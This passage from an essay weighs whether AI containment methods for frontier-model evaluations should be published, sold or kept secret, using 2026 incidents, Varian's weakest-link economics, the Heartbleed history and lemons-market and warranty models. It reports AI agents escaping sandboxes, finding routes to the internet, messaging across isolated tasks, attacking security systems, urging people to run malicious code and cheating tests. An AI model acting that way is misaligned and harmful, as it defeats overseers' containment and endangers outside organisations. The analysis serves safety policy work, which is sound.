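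The guide advises evaluators to turn off internet access when a test does not need it and to sandbox environments carefully, but it presents these steps as ways to stop models from cheating. An open connection can endanger other people's systems as well as spoil a test's result. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

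### How AISI and OpenAI describe their rebuilt environments

Several AISI teams worked on the changes it announced on 1 October, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber security authority. They also worked on how AISI makes decisions about risk during evaluations. AISI called the work a first phase and set out what it still had to do.

A small evaluator can't call on a national security agency, but it can copy AISI's rule against running the riskiest tests until the promised changes are in place. It can also compare the October account with the incident report to see which failure prompted each change. General guidance rarely helps an evaluator this much in judging which measures its own tests need.

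OpenAI has published more often than AISI but has usually included less that outsiders could reuse. In its 18 August account, for example, OpenAI said it had designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough to give a model internet access. It also described monitoring in stages, in which lightweight detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass worrying cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. Both requirements are useful, and evaluators could test their own environments against the first. But OpenAI did not name the isolation software or give the network rules, and it left the details of its monitoring system for a later post.

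OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, covers the release of a model with exceptional hacking ability. It mentions isolation and network controls only in passing but reports at length on how the model behaves. OpenAI set up simulated tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. Four weeks later AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two organisations tested different things, so both results may be right. An outsider cannot learn from either result how well OpenAI's containment would hold if Astra did attack it.

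OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any training run in which a leading model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that other safety-critical industries use, though OpenAI thinks it will be hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The company offered initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation, and said it was working on a fuller framework.

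The account of 23 October deals most directly with containment. OpenAI said it had built an offline environment for training and evaluating its leading models, with several layers of isolation, and had used its strongest models to attack it. The attacking agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, linked the move offline to the year's series of incidents. Other evaluators can learn from this account even without the technical details. AISI's toolkit recommends virtual machines for the highest-risk work, and the October results suggest that an evaluator testing the strongest models should have further barriers behind them.

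OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, adds that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's accounts are closer to guidance than to designs, because an evaluator could adopt that figure as a target but would have to work out how to reach it.

### Settings and unfixed flaws

Organisations have good reason to keep their live configurations secret, but some outsiders need to see them. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to work with independent auditors and evaluators, and an auditor could check little with only the public manual.

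It is harder to keep these details from the model under test. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment that placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Evaluators should therefore assume that a capable agent may learn part of the configuration, and build containment that still works if it does.

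People who find an unfixed flaw usually report it to whoever can repair it. During its tests Astra discovered two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers. An organisation may also let outsiders search for flaws in its own systems. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences. Cathedral will presumably learn of some of these weaknesses long before the public, which may never learn of them.

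Methods for finding weaknesses are safer to publish than the weaknesses themselves. In July 2026 AISI published a case study on using leading models to check its research platform for misconfigurations, as well as early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally. Other evaluators can repeat these exercises on their own systems.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute recommends maximum transparency by default, with different levels of detail for different readers. The post appears on the website of ISED, the Canadian government's industry department. The public would get enough to understand an evaluation's results, trusted bodies such as governments could get more sensitive material under controls, and a system's developer could get a full account of its vulnerabilities. The institute would withhold dangerous test data, attack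 methods that would help malicious users, and a large share of any test questions that could end up in a model's training data.

The institute was writing about evaluation results, but its rule suits containment flaws fairly well. AISI took a similar approach with the test set introduced in its paper *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* It published the tasks based on known types of weakness and kept a further set private to protect security and the integrity of its evaluations. The rule is less helpful when a flaw affects many organisations. If hundreds of evaluators use the same free sandbox, hundreds of strangers need to know about any flaw in it, and some of them may be careless with the information.

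### Near misses and abandoned designs

Incident records have become much easier to find since the summer of 2026. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of incidents during testing, and there are also some accounts of incidents involving products in ordinary use. Anthropic is frank about failures in its own products. It reports, for instance, that Claude carried out an instruction that sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts during an internal security exercise.

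Public reports of near misses are much scarcer. NIST, NSA and CISA include near misses among the events that should trigger a rapid shutdown of the agent's activity, and one of the agencies' ten practices is to share information publicly. But the practice is voluntary, and an organisation can easily keep a near miss quiet because no victim will ask what happened.

OpenAI described the warning signs from May only when it explained the break-in at Hugging Face. Without the break-in, outsiders might never have heard about the agents' messages to one another, a warning that could have helped any evaluator running several agents at once.

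Even less is published about abandoned designs. A team that drops a sandbox because it is slow or unreliable has its next test to prepare and little reason to write about the last attempt. Anthropic did explain one such change in Cowork, its agent for general office work. The program that directs the agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved that program outside, kept code execution inside, and judged that this had little effect on security. Because such accounts are rare, newcomers mainly see designs that succeeded and may spend weeks on an idea that other teams have already given up.

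Publishing an abandoned design is not always safe, because another organisation may still be using it. A general description of what went wrong would usually avoid this problem.

The table shows where examples of each kind of knowledge could be found in early December 2026. The entries on secrecy are partly inferred, since nobody can count what organisations have not disclosed.

| | Open | Restricted | Sold | Secret |
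|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Most official advice; AISI's sandboxing protocol | AISI's direct help to other evaluators | Advice that comes with a vendor's service | Internal rules on acceptable risk |
| Designs and code | Inspect's plug-ins, METR's platform, Claude Code's sandbox | Designs that outside reviewers see | Hosted sandboxes; ready-made tests such as Irregular's | Much of OpenAI's environment; parts of AISI's platform |
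| Live configuration | Default settings of free software | Settings that auditors see | Use of a configured environment, often without a view of its settings | Nearly all of it |
| Known unfixed flaws | Little, unless a flaw leaks | Reports to the supplier or maintainer | Searches by hired security firms | Flaws that the finder has reported to nobody |
| Incident records | Reports by AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular | Irregular's private notices to its customers | No clear example | Probably most near misses and abandoned designs |

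## Why might containment methods belong in the open?

Developers and vendors still withhold some containment methods. The argument for publishing more of them is that a containment failure can harm people who had no part in the test, and any organisation that runs dangerous evaluations can cause one. A method is easy to copy once someone has worked it out, and outsiders who read it may find mistakes that its makers missed. Withholding a good method therefore leaves other evaluators running risks they could have avoided.

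The argument for openness applies to guidance, designs and incident records. Hardly anyone would extend it to live configurations or unfixed flaws, and it doesn't account for what attackers might learn from the published material.

### Who could cause a failure, and who would suffer

Lu points out that a test can harm organisations that do not train, evaluate or host the model. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that Hugging Face, one such organisation, went to the local police before it knew whose models had attacked it. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The agents in AISI's July test also tried to persuade individuals to run malicious code. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment, so it did no damage.

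It is less clear that just any evaluator could cause a failure this serious. The 2026 incidents involved leading models, and AISI could switch off the developers' misuse filters only because the developers treated it as a trusted testing partner. An evaluator without that status could not have repeated the test with the same models. But anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards, and the number of evaluators is growing. The international network of government institutes includes Kenya and Singapore as well as the countries with the largest developers. Inspect Evals offers a free collection of ready-made tests, including hacking tasks. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) described the collection when it held just over 70 tests, and it had grown to more than 200 by the time AISI released its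 Engineering Playbook.

If only a dozen organisations could cause the worst failures, they could share their methods privately and get most of the benefit of publishing them. Publication also reaches evaluators nobody has thought to invite, such as the six-person firm in the earlier example before it won its first contract.

### Copying a method and checking it

A design that is free to download still takes time to get working somewhere else. Volunteers for Inspect Evals rebuild tests described in research papers so that they run in Inspect. Abbas and colleagues organise the volunteers into groups of five to ten engineers under one manager, and each group works for five weeks. The volunteers then run leading models on part of the test and expect scores within 5% of the originals. Larger gaps are fairly common because papers often leave out the exact settings.

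These are tests rather than sandboxes, but a sandbox design with missing settings would probably cause at least as much trouble. Copying therefore does take work, though much less than the two years AISI spent building its platform.

Outside review finds mistakes. Reviewers of Inspect Evals read the logs by hand to confirm that a leading model or a person can complete the tasks, which exposes broken tools and may reveal models that are cheating. Faulty tasks contributed to both AISI's incident and OpenAI's, so this sort of review could remove one cause of containment failures. However, publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will review it.

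### The lowest dyke

The economic argument for openness starts with weakest-link goods, which are shared benefits whose level depends on whoever contributes least. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the example of Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each inhabitant builds the dyke along his own stretch of coast. The lowest stretch determines how much protection everyone gets, because the whole island floods once the sea comes over it. Brooks retells the story in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*.

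Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer systems and compares it with two other cases. A city's walls can illustrate all three. If a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, the city's safety depends on total effort. If the wall is uneven and attackers come over its lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest one counts, safety depends on the best shot.

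In the weakest-link case, two people choose how much effort to make, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The system works with probability *P*, which rises with the smaller of the two efforts, though each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Person *i* values a working system at *vᵢ* and pays *cᵢ* for each unit of effort, so that person's expected payoff is

*P*(min(*x*₁, *x*₂)) × *vᵢ* − *cᵢxᵢ*

Neither person gains anything by doing more than the other. If they raise their efforts together, each is willing to continue until *vᵢP*′(*x*) = *cᵢ*, the point at which another unit of effort costs as much as the added safety is worth. The person with the lower ratio of value to cost reaches that point first, and the other then has no reason to continue alone. They may stop earlier if each expects little effort from the other, but Varian treats the highest level that both would accept as the likely outcome.

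By the same reasoning, a free method could make the whole group safer. Suppose all members of a group value safety equally, but an extra unit of care takes two experienced evaluators a day each and a beginner four days. The group will stop when another unit is no longer worth four days' work. In Varian's model, the best level of care for the whole group depends on the average time, which here is two days, so the group stops too early. If a published method cuts the beginner's time to one day, everyone needs the same time, and the group can reach its best level without anyone forcing it to. A better method that only the two experts could use would not make the system more reliable.

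People seem to behave roughly as this theory predicts. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that people would free ride (leave the work to others) least when the smallest contribution decided the outcome, and most when the largest did. Their experiments strongly confirmed both predictions.

### How far containment resembles the dyke

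An islander who builds a low dyke gets flooded along with everyone else, but a careless evaluator may suffer much less than the company its agent breaks into. The evaluator does suffer some harm, such as suspended tests and lost trust. But if it cares little about harm to outsiders, a free method may not make it more careful.

Varian's work on liability suggests a negligence rule as one remedy. A court sets a standard of care, and only parties that fall short of it pay for a failure. This produces the right level of effort in the weakest-link case, whereas making each party pay regardless of how careful it was does not generally do so. Courts could more easily apply this standard to evaluators if containment methods were public, because it would be hard to blame a small firm for not using a technique it had no way of learning.

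Brooks raises a different objection to the island story, which is that an inhabitant who distrusts his neighbour can build a dyke around his own land. Outsiders can also protect themselves from runaway agents. The maintainer who refused malicious code from AISI's agent knew nothing about AISI's sandbox. However, separate protection takes more work. Brooks imagines a square island divided between two owners, where a dyke around the whole coast needs four lengths of wall. Enclosing each half separately needs five, even if the owners share the inner wall. With containment the difference would be far greater, because millions of organisations would have to defend themselves against mistakes that a few evaluators could prevent.

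The arithmetic also differs from the island's, where raising any stretch except the lowest is pointless. Evaluators can fail separately, so every improvement lowers the overall risk a little. When the individual risks are small, the overall risk is close to their sum, and containment is closer to Varian's total-effort case. The weakest evaluator still matters most if evaluators differ a lot. Suppose nine evaluators each have a 1% yearly risk of a serious failure and a tenth has a 10% risk. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 17.8%. Halving the risk at all nine safer evaluators would lower it to 14.0%, but cutting the tenth's risk to 1% would lower it to 9.6%.

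### Ten evaluators share a method

All these rates are necessarily invented. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the available evidence gives no single estimate of the risk from AI agents that can hack, because studies measure different tasks under different assumptions.

If ten organisations each have a 2% risk of a serious failure in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.3%.

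Two of the organisations now develop a method that halves their risk to 1%. If they keep it private, the chance of at least one failure falls only to 16.6%, because the other eight are as risky as before. If they publish it and all ten adopt it, the chance falls to 9.6%.

The last figure assumes that every organisation adopts the method and benefits equally. If only four of the other eight adopt it, the chance is 13.2%. The 2026 incidents also suggest that some organisations would gain little from a new method, because they had failed to use methods they already knew. Sharing would then help less than the example suggests, but still more than private improvement at two of the ten organisations.

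### A flaw that everyone copies

The main objection is that a flaw in a shared method can affect everyone who uses it. Abbas and colleagues warn of this danger in their own project, where a central collection could become a single point of failure and spread its errors to all its users.

Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that a flaw in the published method, common to everyone who uses it, causes a failure. The chance of at least one failure then rises from 9.6% to 12.3%, still well below the original 18.3%. Sharing stops reducing the risk only when the chance of a failure from a common flaw reaches about 9.7%, or about 7.8% if the alternative is private improvement by two organisations.

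These figures make sharing look safer than it is, because they don't distinguish one failure from ten, and a common flaw can make every organisation fail at once. At the start of the example, an average of 0.20 organisations fail each year, or two in a decade. If all ten adopt a method with a 3% chance of a flaw that makes them all fail, the average rises to 0.40. By this measure, the gain from sharing disappears once the chance of a common flaw exceeds about 1%.

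The same numbers favour sharing if people mainly want to avoid any serious failure, but count against it if they care about the total number of failures. Avoiding even one failure matters most if a single escape could do irreversible harm. The incidents of 2026 were not of that kind, and the harm from such incidents adds up, so their total number matters.

However, the organisations were less independent than the example suggests. Evaluators who never share a design may still rely on the same container program or supplier, as Irregular's four customers did. Only the increase in the risk of a common flaw can therefore be attributed to publication.

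Supporters of openness reply that organisations can use different designs, repair a public flaw faster and have more people review the code. Lu's design for evaluation environments suggests another defence, which is to place the sandbox inside an outer barrier with separate controls, so that a flaw in the sandbox alone does not let the agent out. The table applies each of these defences to the invented example.

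| Invented case | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Average number of organisations that fail |
|---|---|---|
| All ten have a 2% risk | 18.3% | 0.20 |
| Two improve privately to 1% | 16.6% | 0.18 |
| All ten improve to 1% | 9.6% | 0.10 |
| All ten improve, with a 3% chance of a common flaw | 12.3% | 0.40 |
| The same flaw, but quick repair spares seven of the ten | 12.3% | 0.19 |
| Two designs, each used by five organisations and each with its own 3% chance of a flaw | 14.9% | 0.40 |
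| Review cuts the chance of a common flaw to 1% | 10.5% | 0.20 |
| A 3% flaw, but each organisation's separate outer barrier holds nine times in ten | 11.3% | 0.13 |

Using two designs does not lower the average, and it makes a year with at least one failure slightly more likely. But it cuts the chance that common flaws hit all ten organisations in the same year from 3% to 0.09%. Quick repair greatly reduces the average if the first victim notices the failure and tells the others. The separate outer barriers lower the average most, but only because the example assumes that they don't share a flaw. If all ten organisations copied the outer barrier from the same website, they would lose much of this benefit.

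### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

The history of OpenSSL, a free library that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic, illustrates these replies. In March 2012 its developers released a version without a necessary length check, which allowed strangers to read pieces of a server's memory that could include passwords and encryption keys. The flaw, known as Heartbleed, became public in April 2014. Anyone could have read the faulty code during those two years, and a member of the OpenSSL team had reviewed it before release without spotting the error.

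Few people were checking OpenSSL's code. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer, although some of the world's richest companies depended on it. Researchers at Google and at Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, eventually found the flaw independently.

After Heartbleed, large technology companies paid for more work on OpenSSL through the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The OpenSSL team also began requiring review of every change. People have continued to find serious flaws in the library, partly because more people are now looking.

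Variety limited the damage, because servers that used a different encryption library or an older version of OpenSSL did not have the flaw. Later in 2014, Google and the developers of the operating system OpenBSD released their own variants of OpenSSL, which added variety but also created more code to maintain. OpenSSL released a corrected version on the day the flaw was announced, and operators who paid attention repaired their servers quickly. Some servers were still vulnerable years later because nobody had updated them.

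A containment tool will have far fewer users than OpenSSL, so its maintainers should not expect strangers to find its flaws unprompted. Adding reviewers may not be enough either. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that a system with more backup can become less reliable, because each person may leave the work to the others. If five evaluators agree to review a new sandbox design, each may assume the other four will study the difficult part. It would be safer to make one named person responsible for each part and treat any other readers as a bonus.

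### Skill that nobody has written down

Another objection is that reading a published method does not give people the skill needed to use it. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that none succeeded using published articles alone, and that the successful ones had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser. Experts often know things they do not think to write down or cannot easily put into words.

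Containment requires some unwritten skill. An experienced engineer may sense that an agent's log looks wrong before they can explain why. AISI's failure in July 2026 was mostly one of judgement, even though its written advice was good.

But software differs from a laser, because a working copy contains many of its makers' decisions. If a sandbox blocks the internet by default, a beginner benefits from that decision without understanding the reasons for it. Beginners can also check some results without being able to design the system. Lu observes that checking a particular safety condition can be easier than solving the task an agent is working on. Checking is often easier for the people running the test too, since sending a trial connection from a sandbox takes less skill than building its network controls.

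Publishers can also write down more of the judgement involved. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* lists what makes up an evaluation's security, including the scope of the test, its outgoing connections, the agent's privileges, the conditions for stopping and who must respond to a problem. If a published design required users to specify each of these before a test, the firm of six would at least know which decisions it had to make. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends using lessons from incidents and evaluations to improve later tests, and published incident records let evaluators learn from other people's incidents as well as their own.

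Some skills still need a teacher. Inspect Evals volunteers spend their first week on training, write a plan that the manager and a fellow volunteer review, and then check one another's work in pairs. Evaluators could teach containment similarly, using public code for practice. Teaching each additional person has a cost, unlike sharing the code, so open publication can't provide teaching to everyone for free.

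### Groups that are not ready

Easy-to-use tools may also encourage groups to run tests they cannot safely contain. AISI says sharing its technical work "lowers the barrier for others", and it wrote the Playbook partly for individual researchers running their first evaluation. Most first evaluations are harmless, but the same free platform can also run hacking agents.

If all ten organisations adopt the published method, the chance of at least one failure falls to 9.6%. But if the method's availability also attracts five newcomers, each with a 2% risk, the chance returns to 18.3%. Varian reaches a similar conclusion for weakest-link systems, which become less reliable as they gain members because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome.

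The calculation assumes that the newcomers would not have run any tests without the published method. Some would have run them anyway in a worse sandbox, and publication makes those groups safer. No good evidence shows which kind of newcomer is more common. Access to a capable model and a ready-made hacking test probably tempts more people to run tests than a well-built sandbox does, though a sandbox that installs in ten minutes does remove one reason to wait.

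Keeping containment methods secret is a poor way to stop unprepared groups from running dangerous evaluations, because some will run them anyway, without those methods. Developers could hold these groups back more directly by requiring proof of sound containment before granting access to their models with safeguards lowered. This would not stop anyone from testing an open-weight model, but those who publish sandboxes for such tests can make the safest settings the default and state plainly which tests each sandbox is too weak to contain.

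### Who keeps the code in repair

Using containment may resemble building a dyke, but inventing and maintaining a method is closer to Varian's best-shot case, because everyone can copy the best version available. Varian finds that in this case only the party with the most to gain relative to its costs will contribute, and the others will free ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer also found the most free riding in the best-shot case in their experiments. A sandbox is worth sharing widely because everyone can copy it, but this also gives each user a reason to leave the repairs to somebody else.

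OpenSSL before Heartbleed fits this description well, while Inspect is in better condition so far. AISI and METR, which contributes to the code, both need the software for their own work, so they have a reason to fix problems even if others benefit for free. But maintaining Inspect Evals has also depended on outside money. AISI paid for its development and upkeep, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of the volunteers.

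The maintainers of Inspect Evals also have to repeat their manual checks whenever someone updates a test, which Abbas and colleagues call a substantial burden and hope to automate. Containment code needs rechecking even when nobody has changed it, because the models it has to contain keep improving. In October 2026 AISI wrote that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. Unless maintainers remove an abandoned sandbox or mark it as out of date, people can keep downloading it without any warning.

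## Why might containment methods be sold or kept private?

Good containment is expensive to build and needs constant upkeep, and revenue from selling it can pay for both. A company that sells access to a sandbox also has a reason to maintain it, because customers can stop paying if it becomes outdated. The vendor and customer can agree in advance who is responsible for what, and a specialist may run an environment better than each laboratory could on its own.

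### What good containment costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to compute costs, though the share varies considerably between kinds of training and evaluation. At that rate, monitoring a test whose models cost $500,000 to run would cost about another $100,000. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a company spokesperson said the cost reflects internal research, so an outside evaluator's share could be quite different.

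The estimate leaves out engineers' time and weeks of delay, which may cost more. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". It stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly to strengthen those environments. In mid-August, many workloads for its Astra model were still paused because they had not moved to an environment that met the new standard.

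Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that its product teams stopped developing most new features. If each engineer costs $400,000 a year, three months of work by all 150 would cost $15 million. Only part of that would be a containment cost, since the work covered security across the company. Anthropic admits the effort still missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

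Finding past failures is expensive too. When Anthropic searched its records for signs of internet access, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed them all. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, three of which it had announced in July, and nothing else as serious.

A sandbox also needs to be attacked again with each stronger model. Anthropic uses unreleased models to try to break out of its isolation software so it can fix the weaknesses they find. The six-person firm from the earlier example has no such models of its own, and a vendor that works for several large developers is more likely to get access to them.

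### What a specialist can add

A specialist vendor can spread the costs of containment over many customers. Somebody must always be available to stop a run, and covering all 168 hours in a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. That would use up most of a six-person firm. A vendor with 20 customers would need only about a fifth of a person for each, provided that one person at a time can handle all the alarms. The vendor also sees more tests than any single customer, and can use what goes wrong in one to protect the others.

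A company that sells a containment method and a company that buys it can agree in a contract who tests the internet connection before each run, who watches the logs, how soon each must report a problem and who pays for any damage. Free software usually comes without a warranty, so its users are responsible for all of this themselves.

Irregular's tests show why such terms matter. According to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026), Irregular accepted some of the responsibility for the open internet connection but also pointed to how its customers had set up their own software. ComplexDiscovery notes that the contract terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they covered this. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. One of the models reached the database of a business that had not signed one, so any claim that business made would depend on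 the general law.

### Five laboratories and twenty small evaluators

Suppose a containment system costs $10 million to build. Five large laboratories would each pay up to $3 million for it, and twenty small evaluators would each pay up to $0.2 million. Together they value the system at $19 million, so it is worth building. But no laboratory would build it alone, because it is worth only $3 million to each of them.

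A vendor that charges everyone $3 million sells only to the five laboratories, taking in $15 million and making a $5 million profit. The twenty small evaluators go without, even though one more copy of the software costs almost nothing. If the vendor charges $0.2 million, all 25 will buy, but it will take in only $5 million. Because it can foresee that this won't cover the $10 million cost of the system, it won't build it at that price. Any single price high enough to cover the cost shuts out the small evaluators.

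Tiered prices, which charge large customers more than small ones, solve this problem.

| Price to each laboratory | Price to each small evaluator | Buyers | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $3 million | 5 | $15 million | $5 million profit; small evaluators excluded |
| $0.2 million | $0.2 million | 25 | $5 million | Never built |
| $3 million | $0.2 million | 25 | $19 million | $9 million profit |
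| $1.2 million | $0.2 million | 25 | $10 million | Covers the cost exactly |
| $2 million | Free | 25 | $10 million | Covers the cost exactly |

The vendor would prefer the third row, in which it takes the full $19 million and its customers are no better off than if they had bought nothing. Competition or hard bargaining by the laboratories could push prices towards those in the last two rows. Tiered prices work only if the vendor can tell its customers apart and stop the small ones from reselling. That should be fairly easy here because the large laboratories are few and well known.

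But small customers may need a lot of help. If each takes up $50,000 of the vendor's time, serving all twenty at $200,000 still adds $3 million to its profit. If each takes up $250,000, the vendor loses money on each and will turn them away. This could be bad for everyone else, because the $200,000 that a small evaluator will pay does not include the harm that better containment would spare outsiders. If that protection is worth another $100,000 per evaluator, the total benefit of $300,000 exceeds the $250,000 cost, but no vendor would provide the service without a subsidy.

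The example also leaves out the work of maintaining the system after it is built. A vendor that sells copies for a single payment has little reason to do that work, so customers who want it should prefer a yearly subscription that they can cancel.

### What the vendors offer

Vendors' websites show what they sell but are poor evidence of how well it works. Irregular advertises a "proprietary Evaluation Platform" that connects to a customer's model or to the software around it, and a library of hacking tasks at five levels of difficulty. It writes most of the tasks itself, because models may have memorised the solutions to public ones. That is a good reason to keep the tasks secret, but not necessarily the design of the sandbox where models attempt them.

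Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, which announced the 2025 funding round, put the company's annual revenue in the "millions". According to Globes, by September 2026 the company had 50 employees and was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, more than three times the figure reported a year earlier, though the deal was not yet complete.

Straiker, another security company, offers a sandbox for high-risk agents called Heimdall. The design assumes the agent has already taken over the machine it runs on (Chandrasekar and Actis, 2026, *Heimdall*). Each attempt starts on a new virtual machine with new credentials. Separate systems, which the agent's machine cannot control, filter connections, keep the records and shut everything down if necessary. If a critical control fails, the test stops, and the next one cannot begin until checks confirm that nothing from the last one has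 survived.

Straiker has made much of the design public. Other engineers could copy its main ideas, so the company presumably expects customers to pay for the hardware, the finished software and the work of running the system. Chandrasekar and Actis do not give a price. They describe the attacks Straiker uses to test Heimdall but do not report the results.

Cloud companies sell sandboxes for many purposes besides evaluation. Inspect's free add-on package supports two of these companies, Modal Labs and Daytona. Whiting reported in *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In October 2026* that Modal raised $750 million in October at a valuation of $15.75 billion. That is more than ten times Irregular's valuation, but it reflects demand for AI computing in general. The package creates a new Modal sandbox for each task and closes it afterwards, so the user doesn't have to run a cluster of computers.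 According to PyPI, tasks that need several linked containers work with Daytona but not with Modal. The firm of six would have to check this before choosing where to build its practice network.

Other firms sell complete evaluations. Gray Swan attacks leading models before their release, and Frontier Security tests models commercially. ComplexDiscovery describes a test in which Frontier Security ran AISI's free software on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An overly permissive network setting let the model look up the answers. The model did not have unrestricted internet access, so the mistake mainly spoiled the test, but it was another wrong setting in a test environment run by professionals.

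### A market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. A buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only what an average one is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars on offer and then the price. In the worst case, only lemons remain on the market.

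The same could happen with sandboxes. Suppose a good one costs its vendor $1 million a year per customer and is worth $1.4 million to that customer, while a bad one costs $0.3 million and is worth $0.4 million. If half the vendors are good and buyers can't tell which, a buyer will pay at most $0.9 million. Good vendors would lose money at that price, so they leave. Buyers realise that only bad sandboxes remain, and the price falls to $0.4 million or less. Good vendors and their customers never trade, though both would gain at a price of, say, $1.2 million. With these figures, good vendors stay only if they make up at least 60% of vendors.

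Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is telling a good sandbox from a bad one. Telling them apart is probably harder than judging a used car, whose faults usually show within a few months. A bad sandbox may go years without an incident because no model in it tried to leave, or it may leak without anyone noticing.

The seller may not know about the leak either. Irregular, for example, did not know for about three months. So Akerlof's argument applies best to what a vendor does know, such as how many people watch its alarms and how often it checks the network. The vendor can cut back on both without the customer noticing. Small evaluators are more likely to buy a poor service because they lack the specialists to inspect a vendor and the bargaining power to insist on an inspection, which large laboratories have.

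Irregular's success after its failures has several possible explanations. Its chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, told Globes that the bad publicity had not hurt the company and that its work with leading laboratories had grown. The laboratories may have inspected the repairs and been satisfied, or they may have had no better way to judge the alternatives. Investors may expect demand for testing to keep growing.

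### Tests, certificates and guarantees

Independent testing could help buyers if the testers examine the actual system. *Vendor Security Assessment*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises buyers of network equipment that audits based on a vendor's own documents are unlikely to provide useful evidence. It says independent evidence must concern the same hardware and code that the customer is buying. The customer must be able to repeat all the checks, and someone must repeat a random selection of them.

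For a sandbox, this would mean sending trial connections from the machines that will run the test. Certifying the design would not have caught Irregular's misconfiguration, and a certificate issued in January may be unreliable by June if the vendor has changed its settings or the models have improved. Certification would be more useful if it required a new check before each high-risk test.

An open standard for testing sandboxes would let vendors keep their designs private while customers compared the results. Firewall testing offers a precedent. Someone has to pay for tests, and according to the University of New Hampshire's testing laboratory, UNH-IOL (2022), cost and complexity drove many organisations that tested products such as firewalls out of the business. Distrust of "pay-to-play schemes" damaged the credibility of some that remained. Vendors and testers then formed open groups to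 agree on common methods. One of them, NetSecOPEN, brought together more than a dozen testing laboratories and vendors and created an open standard for testing firewalls. Vendors would help to write a sandbox standard too, so customers should also have a say in it.

A warranty can reveal quality without an inspection because it costs a bad vendor more than a good one. In the example above, suppose that a good sandbox fails in 2% of years and a bad one in 20%. A vendor charges $1.2 million and promises to pay the customer $5 million after a failure. The promise costs a good vendor an average of $0.1 million a year, which leaves a profit of $0.1 million. It costs a bad vendor an average of $1 million a year, so a bad vendor making the same offer would lose $0.1 million a year. Only good vendors would offer the warranty, so buyers could use it to identify them.

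A warranty works only if customers notice the failures. If they notice half of them, the promise costs a bad vendor just $0.5 million, and the vendor makes $0.4 million a year by posing as a good one. A warranty needs reliable logs, preferably ones that the vendor does not control. The vendor also needs enough money to keep its promise. A flaw common to 20 customers could produce claims of $100 million at once, which a small company could hardly pay without insurance.

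Warranties do not protect third parties. Legal liability could make vendors and laboratories take account of the harm a model does to third parties, but nobody can yet say with confidence how a court would rule. ComplexDiscovery describes measures such as continuous monitoring and limits on outgoing connections as recognised practice, but not as a settled legal standard of care for AI evaluations.

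### Patents and trade secrets

A company can protect a containment method with a patent or keep it as a trade secret. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, generally for 20 years from the application date. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. It can last indefinitely, but it does not protect against a rival that works out the same method independently, and it ends when the information becomes public.

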